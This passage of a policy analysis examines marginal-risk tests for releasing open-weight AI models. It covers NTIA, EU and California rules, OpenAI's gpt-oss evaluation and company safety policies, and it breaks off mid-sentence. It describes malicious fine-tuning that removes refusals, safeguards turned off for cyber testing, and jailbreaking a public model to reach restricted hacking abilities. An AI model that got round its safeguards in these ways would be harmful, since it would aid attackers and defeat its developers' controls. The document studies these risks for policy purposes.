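Marginal risk is easiest to measure when misuse is common, as with fake intimate images. For catastrophes, there may be no cases to count. GovAI notes that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave too little evidence to quantify the absolute risk with confidence.

Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempted biological attack will succeed from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The model would then add an average of 100 deaths per attempt. A trial with 153 participants would almost certainly produce no successes in either group, and therefore no significant difference between them.

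Kapoor and colleagues left out scenarios in which AI itself takes control, and acknowledged that their six steps cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They allowed speculative threats to be used by researchers who explained why the results should apply more generally. The laboratory trial is an example, since it tested ordinary skills that a real attacker would also need. But it can show only whether one obstacle has become smaller, and someone still has to judge how much that changes the chance of a disaster.

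An open release is permanent, which makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring benefits worth 20 over its useful life, but sees a 10% chance that publishing it will cause harm worth 100. Publishing now has an average net benefit of 10, which looks worthwhile. But if the developer could wait a year, lose benefits worth 4 and find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, it would publish only if the model was safe. There is a 90% chance of that, so waiting has an average net benefit of 14.4.

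Waiting is better in this example even though publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average. The advantage disappears if the developer learns very little in the extra year, or if somebody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. The developer of a closed service has less need to wait, because it can launch the service, watch for trouble and withdraw it.

Kapoor and colleagues agreed that releasing weights is irreversible. They did not present their framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. Its six steps do not include weighing the added risk against the added benefits, or counting what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

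The assessment also goes out of date while the weights remain available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later. It recommends testing again after any material change, such as new training or access to new tools. Retesting works well for a developer preparing its next version, but it comes too late for weights that are already public.

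## How governments have applied the marginal-risk test to open weights

The US government took up the marginal-risk test within months of Kapoor and colleagues proposing it. Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with downloadable weights and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its recommendations that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

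The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition included models that had safeguards.

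In practice, NTIA used a threshold of 10 billion parameters, but size was already a poor guide to capability. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

### Three baselines at once

Kapoor and colleagues had left analysts to choose a baseline. NTIA used three, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with comparable closed models.
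- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already public.

Together, the conditions compare a new model with the most dangerous existing baseline. Suppose again that 2 in 100 attempted crimes succeed without AI, 2.5 with closed models and 3 with existing open models. If a new open model raised the number to 3.2, its marginal risk would be 0.2 successes per 100 attempts, although criminals would succeed 60% more often than without AI.

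NTIA thought the third condition mattered mainly for policies that would restrict weights, since a ban works best on models that are not yet public. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. But its test does little to support this warning, because the second unsafe model adds almost no risk.

### Why NTIA decided against restrictions

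NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, helped with weapons more than the internet did. The 2026 trials superseded that finding for biology problems solved on a computer, but not for laboratory work. NTIA thought open weights might help hackers most with scam emails in the near term, but called the overall marginal risk for hacking unclear.

As in Kapoor and colleagues' analysis, the clearest and best-documented harm came from fake sexual images. The models used to make them had well under 10 billion parameters, so a restriction on the models covered by the order would not have applied to them.

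NTIA also considered how foreign governments might use open models. Many American open models were then better than most closed models built elsewhere, so a rival country could use them to avoid some of the effects of US limits on chip exports. But OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, which suggested that such groups would use closed models even when open ones were available.

Against these risks NTIA set much the same benefits that Kapoor and colleagues had described, and it could not tell which were greater overall.

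The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered restricting weights, monitoring them, or leaving developers alone and perhaps encouraging openness. It chose monitoring because the evidence was not good enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering some of the missing evidence, and it would not have bound developers abroad. Some commenters argued that a ban would violate the constitutional right to free speech, since some courts had protected open-source software as speech.

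Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who favor restriction, but it wanted the government to help produce the evidence. It recognized that proof that a model is too dangerous to release might come only after its release, because most research examines models that are already public.

### What would have triggered action

NTIA proposed that the government keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set thresholds for them and prepare possible responses. They would test leading closed models, because open models tend to gain the same abilities months or years later. They would also measure this delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", because a restriction is most useful before open models gain the ability.

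If a warning sign crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would consider acting. It could forbid the release of the weights, allow only hosted access, or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

NTIA did not set actual thresholds, but it gave an example for the risk that AI helps a lone attacker make a weapon. Each column below shows the least qualified person who could make the weapon with the model's help.

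| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any response | Any response | Any response | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any response | Any response | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any response | Any response | Models or materials | None |
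| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | None | None |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed services for a class of models. "Materials" means restricting what the attacker needs to buy, and "fine-tuning" means tightening security on services that let customers retrain a closed model. For example, if someone with a master's degree could make a weapon from unregulated specialist supplies, officials would consider restricting either the models or the supplies.

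This sample trigger does not fit NTIA's own definition of marginal risk very well, because it is closer to a limit on absolute capability. NTIA wanted experts to consider how much extra help a model gives, but the table depends on what a person can do with the model. It does not subtract what the same person could do with a closed service or an older open model. Two equally capable models would therefore fall in the same cell, even if the second added no risk.

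### Monitoring under the Trump administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NTIA's recommendations had never been binding, and there is no sign that any agency adopted its list of risks with thresholds and responses. But another part of the Commerce Department, the US AI Safety Institute, has done some of the monitoring. NTIA had expected the institute to test leading models, and it continued testing after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

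CAISI now estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones. It combines results from many tests into one score. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves 20% of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 71%. CAISI can then look for the earlier American model with the closest score.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this method to a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released about six months earlier, and in hacking, one released about four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

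By these estimates, NTIA has very little time to make policy on hacking risks. It took nine months after the executive order just to recommend that the government keep monitoring open-weight models.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, had set a deadline for publishing the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was therefore well below the closed-model baseline but clearly above the open-model one.

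NTIA had wanted this kind of testing before release. But UK AISI and CAISI did not say what score would have been too high, and neither government had an obvious way to stop a company in Beijing from releasing a model. By September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed K3 among the most capable open-weight models.

The tests also leave out part of the marginal risk. To compare the models' full abilities, the institutes turned off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build a working attack in ten tests. An open model that scores below a closed one may still be more useful to a criminal if the closed service would block them.

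### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act (2024) instead requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the first two duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about its design and use.

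The exemption does not cover a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

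The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Matching those models is therefore a reason for regulation under the Act, although a marginal-risk test would treat it as a reason to allow release.

In July 2025, the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code relaxes some requirements based on comparisons with other models. A company that signs can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must itself have acceptable risks, and the company must know enough about it to compare the two. Signatories also do not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. Meta, then the best-known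 American publisher of open weights, declined to sign. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It has no exemption for open weights. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not forbid a release, but a large company that breaks its own framework can be fined. So if the framework judges models by marginal risk, the company's choice of baseline has some legal force.

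SB 53 also contains a small marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline is a world without such models, so a company cannot excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's open model also gives them.

Federal policy is more permissive. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models for business and research, and left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It also asked NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models, which NTIA had proposed monitoring for danger a year earlier.

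Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model exactly as capable as one whose weights are already public. The company wants to publish its own model's weights under a fully open licence.

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA's test (never binding) | Added risk | Almost no case for restriction |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, as a sign of capability | Full duties for systemic risk, unless the company wins an exception |
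| EU Code of Practice | Whether the risks are acceptable | Fewer checks if the existing model is a suitable reference |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | Not covered |
| US federal policy | The developer's choice | No general limit on publication |

If a more efficient method let the company train the same model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption of systemic risk in Europe would disappear, although the model would be just as dangerous. If training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the European presumption would hold and California's law would apply too. A developer can measure compute before anyone knows what the model can do, whereas marginal risk requires a comparison that is often unavailable until late in the process. It makes sense to use compute to decide which models need closer testing, as NTIA suggested.

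### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

The first major federal restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

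Such an order works on a hosted service, but it can also push customers towards models that no company controls. AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) linked the restrictions to growing demand for open models. An assessment of marginal risk should count the users who leave a monitored service to run a private copy of an open model.

After Kimi K3's launch in July, the Trump administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on weights people can download. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that there was still no blanket ban by mid-October and describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

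In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China argued that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could build complete attacks about as well as a closed model announced five months earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a slightly larger gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models. There is no agreed point at which the government would act, and this matters more than whether the gap is five months or seven.

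The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running and sharing information about threats. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

NTIA's warning about foreign developers has become more important since 2024, when American companies published many of the best open models and restricting them might have delayed everyone else. Hedlin notes that most capable open models are now Chinese. A law that stopped only American developers from publishing would leave those models available, so it would have little marginal benefit unless an American company was about to release something considerably more dangerous.

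## OpenAI's marginal-risk test before releasing gpt-oss in 2025

On 5 August 2025, nearly six years after it finished releasing GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but can run on a single high-end processor. Before the release, OpenAI measured marginal risk, which NTIA had recommended that the government do before restricting open weights.

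Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would train the released model further. OpenAI therefore trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, and measured what they could do. Wallace and colleagues described the method only in general terms and kept the altered models private, a form of selective disclosure.

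### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives beginners meaningfully more help towards making a known biological threat than they could get without it. The level above High is called "Critical". Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but not self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below High in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

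OpenAI asked two questions:

- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss until it reached High?
- Would the release significantly advance what open models could already do?

The High level is an absolute limit, though it is defined partly by comparison with what beginners could do without the model. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk. A developer needs both tests because a model can be dangerous without being more dangerous than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

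### The imagined attacker and the comparison models

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Shevlane and Dafoe would have placed this attacker in the "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use the weights but not produce them. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods.

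The test gives a generous estimate of what most criminals could do, but it isn't an upper limit. METR, which reviewed the test, pointed out that it did not cover organisations with more resources. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from that model.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did worse than o3 was presumably below High too. In the biology tests, OpenAI also used o3 to estimate what an attacker might get from a closed service by bypassing its safeguards, so it tested a version of o3 that does not refuse requests.

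### The results

| Test of the fine-tuned model | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Too close to separate from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
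| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |

Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the altered model no longer refused to answer, but the model still scored below o3 overall. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the outside tests. It finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it did not test them.

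Scientists with doctorates wrote out the 52 unpublished procedures, which they had used themselves, and added three questions to each about what might go wrong. The answers were not online, so a model could not look them up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below 36.4% on these questions, the score that separated the top fifth of the experts from the rest, and below the median expert on the published procedures.

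Fine-tuning for hacking achieved very little. The puzzles ask a player to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level puzzles, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general problems unrelated to hacking, such as giving up on promising approaches or wasting time on slow commands.

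Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts at each puzzle, the model could solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not significantly advance it. They wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

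### Which way the comparison is biased

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses but compared it with rival open models that it had not fine-tuned. Suppose gpt-oss scores 50 before fine-tuning and 56 after, while a rival scores 52 without fine-tuning. In this comparison, gpt-oss would appear 4 points ahead. But if the same training would have raised the rival to 58, an attacker would do better with the rival, and releasing gpt-oss would add nothing to what attackers could already do, as measured by this test.

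The unequal treatment therefore probably makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, since some of its 3-to-5-point lead over DeepSeek may reflect OpenAI's extra training rather than the model itself. This strengthens OpenAI's finding that the risk was small.

In the comparison with the High threshold, however, any weakness in OpenAI's fine-tuning makes gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and that an attacker with better tools might get more from the model.

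Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses may also understate the marginal risk, as turning off safeguards did in the UK AISI and CAISI tests. A criminal who can't get past a closed service's safeguards gains more from gpt-oss than the difference in scores shows.

Test scores also leave out cost and convenience, as Wallace and colleagues recognised. DeepSeek R1 is built on DeepSeek v3, which needs far more expensive hardware than gpt-oss-120b. Even if R1 and gpt-oss-120b scored the same, many more people could run gpt-oss-120b privately.

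The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so they did not measure marginal risk relative to other open models. The model card's claim about advancing open models therefore covers only biology. A dangerous advance in hacking still seems unlikely, given how badly gpt-oss did in the simulated networks.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and records of the same procedure applied to o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

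METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, which show that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. Among other changes made in response to the review, OpenAI corrected a test of laboratory procedures that had been overestimating the models' performance and tested every model again.

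That test was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests for o3 on which the model had not beaten the experts, so it might decide whether a later model counted as High. A reviewer suggested dropping it because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed.

METR also asked for clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it judges all the evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR counted this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

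Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below High. They can more easily check its claim about marginal risk, because anyone can download gpt-oss and other open models and compare them. But as with GPT-2, OpenAI didn't publish what score would have stopped the release, so outsiders don't know how large a lead would have counted as a significant advance.

METR's review was limited to recommending changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days using data it could obtain. It did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights at all. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account of the review. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the paper.

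### How a moving baseline lets risk build up

OpenAI expanded its baseline during the test. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out. According to the model card, these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out in biology. Their earlier release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

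Including the new models was reasonable, since attackers could download them too. But the procedure becomes a problem when developers repeat it. Suppose they agree that a new open model may score at most 5 points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge. The best open model scores 50, and five new models follow, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. The table shows the results under three rules: this one, a limit of 5 points above the original 50, and an absolute limit of 65.

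| Release | Score | At most 5 points above the best open model | At most 5 points above the original 50 | Absolute limit of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 58 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 62 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 66 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 70 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All five releases pass under the moving baseline, even though together they add 20 points and the second already fails against the fixed baseline. This can happen without dishonesty or carelessness, because each developer correctly reports a small increase. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them making a clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

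Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error several points wide, so a model that is really 7 points ahead could easily appear to be 4 points ahead and pass. The next developer would then compare its model against that higher level.

### Defences and closed models advance too

A defender of moving baselines can reply that the world also changes between releases. By the fifth release, companies that make DNA to order may screen customers more carefully, or hospitals may detect outbreaks sooner. A score of 70 might then be no more dangerous than a score of 50 was at the start. A rule tied permanently to the original baseline would not account for this progress and could block useful models for no benefit.

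This is right in principle, but somebody has to assess the defences, as Kapoor and colleagues' framework requires. Wallace and colleagues measured only what the models could do, and thought society still needed to invest in stronger defences. A developer that wants credit for better defences should be able to say which ones have improved and why they would stop the added misuse.

Closed models also advance, which can lower the marginal risk of an open one, but this baseline can move very quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI considered o3 well below High in hacking. Just over a year later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached Critical. An open model far more dangerous than gpt-oss could now score below the best closed one. That comparison would be a poor measure of marginal risk, because the closed model would still have its safeguards.

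A developer can keep an absolute limit alongside the relative one, as OpenAI did with High. In the table, a limit of 65 would allow the first three models but not the fourth, even though the fourth is no bigger a step than the others. This allows small, harmless advances but still sets an end point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

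Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model for certain tasks. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but this did not clearly lower the model's biology scores. If no method works, a developer that respects an absolute limit has to stop publishing the weights of its most capable models, whatever its rivals do.

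### Company policies that depend on rivals

In October 2025 GovAI reviewed the safety policies of 13 organisations and found that at least six took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Those policies differ considerably in how much leeway they give the companies.

| Company and policy | Role of rival models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
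| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company may proceed despite high risk across the industry, partly because its own contribution is relatively small |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company may reduce security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Assessors consider what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
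| Amazon, February 2025 | Assessors consider what a model adds to public research and tools, which may include rival models |

OpenAI was still using its policy in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and in September it used the policy to classify Astra. By then OpenAI was revising the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. Meta has a newer policy, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* calls the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the table's wording for Meta may no longer apply.

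Only the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic clearly let a company apply weaker safeguards because of what a rival has done. The Microsoft and Amazon policies compare a model with existing tools to decide whether it is dangerous. This could have a similar effect, since a model that adds little to what is available may never trigger the stricter safeguards.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attached conditions to the clause. Before reducing its safeguards, the company would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Critics still objected to the clause when it appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

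Meeting these conditions would be hard. GovAI points out that a company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. But developers keep some safeguards secret, and they can struggle to assess even their own models. When Claude Opus 4 was released, for example, Anthropic had not established whether the model needed the company's stricter safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to conclude that its rival is careless.

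Even a correct assessment might not justify weaker safeguards. GovAI argues that a second poorly protected model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first one, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, by contrast, increase with the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 100 people a year, a second that is equally popular and error-prone will give such advice to roughly another 100.

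GovAI compares this situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each owner can argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold every owner liable anyway. Read literally, Meta's 2025 definition has the same weakness, because if two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would be labelled "critical".

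### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic has loosened its rules on when it may relax its own safeguards in response to rivals. In 2023 it would have done so only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to regulate.

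Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, no longer promises to keep the absolute risk of the company's models acceptable regardless of what others do. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone, such as maintaining its existing protections against biological misuse, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

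Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are the kind of field-wide rule that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted, but the company does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing catastrophic risk and it has not matched them. Bostrom's argument applies in the first case, since a developer with a long lead has time to wait.

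If Anthropic relies on a marginal-risk argument to proceed despite high risk across the industry, the policy also requires it to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and a trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small.

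An Anthropic employee argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, although readers could easily have thought Anthropic's commitments were binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises the company would not honour. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

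The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made those promises depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but Anthropic's changes are plain from the text of its policy.

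Clauses of this kind are riskier for open weights than for hosted services, because a company can restore a hosted service's filters if the rival improves or the judgement was wrong. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would also be hard to meet with an open model. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy has no such condition, and it separately allows lower security if the company judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

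## Two releases of models skilled at hacking in 2026

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the model could not break into a simulated network without hints. By spring 2026, AI models could find serious flaws in the software that most computers run and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Such a model can help a company find and repair flaws in its own software, or help a criminal break in.

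Anthropic kept its model's hacking skills and restricted who could use them, while Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed some of its model's hacking skills before letting anyone download the model.

### Anthropic's invitation-only programme

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

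Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its partners at launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Access was by invitation only, with no self-serve sign-up, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeed. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The arrangement was structured access in Shevlane's sense, and its main control was the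 procedure for choosing users.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair the most important software. It expected that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some of these would reach people with no commitment to using them safely. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

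By 2 June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of roughly 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join once they met the company's security requirements. Repairing the flaws takes longer than finding them. Programmers would have to repair about 55 a day to finish within six months, and users would then have to install the updates.

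Mythos 5 succeeded the preview and went to a small group of vetted partners, while the public received Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) describes as based on Mythos 5. A US government export order in June led Anthropic to turn both models off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, and Mythos 5.1 also went only to a few vetted organisations.

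By September the restriction had narrowed. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers.

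This arrangement lets millions of people use the model for ordinary work, but it also lets attackers try to jailbreak it. Outsiders could not do this in April because they had no access to any version of Mythos Preview. Since September, someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may gain much the same abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, although Anthropic can still close that person's account.

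### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and offered it through its apps and API the same day. It published the weights on 4 November, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about hacking. As Moonshot trained the model further, it became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the exercises the model practised on. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

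Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the program's usual protections turned on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

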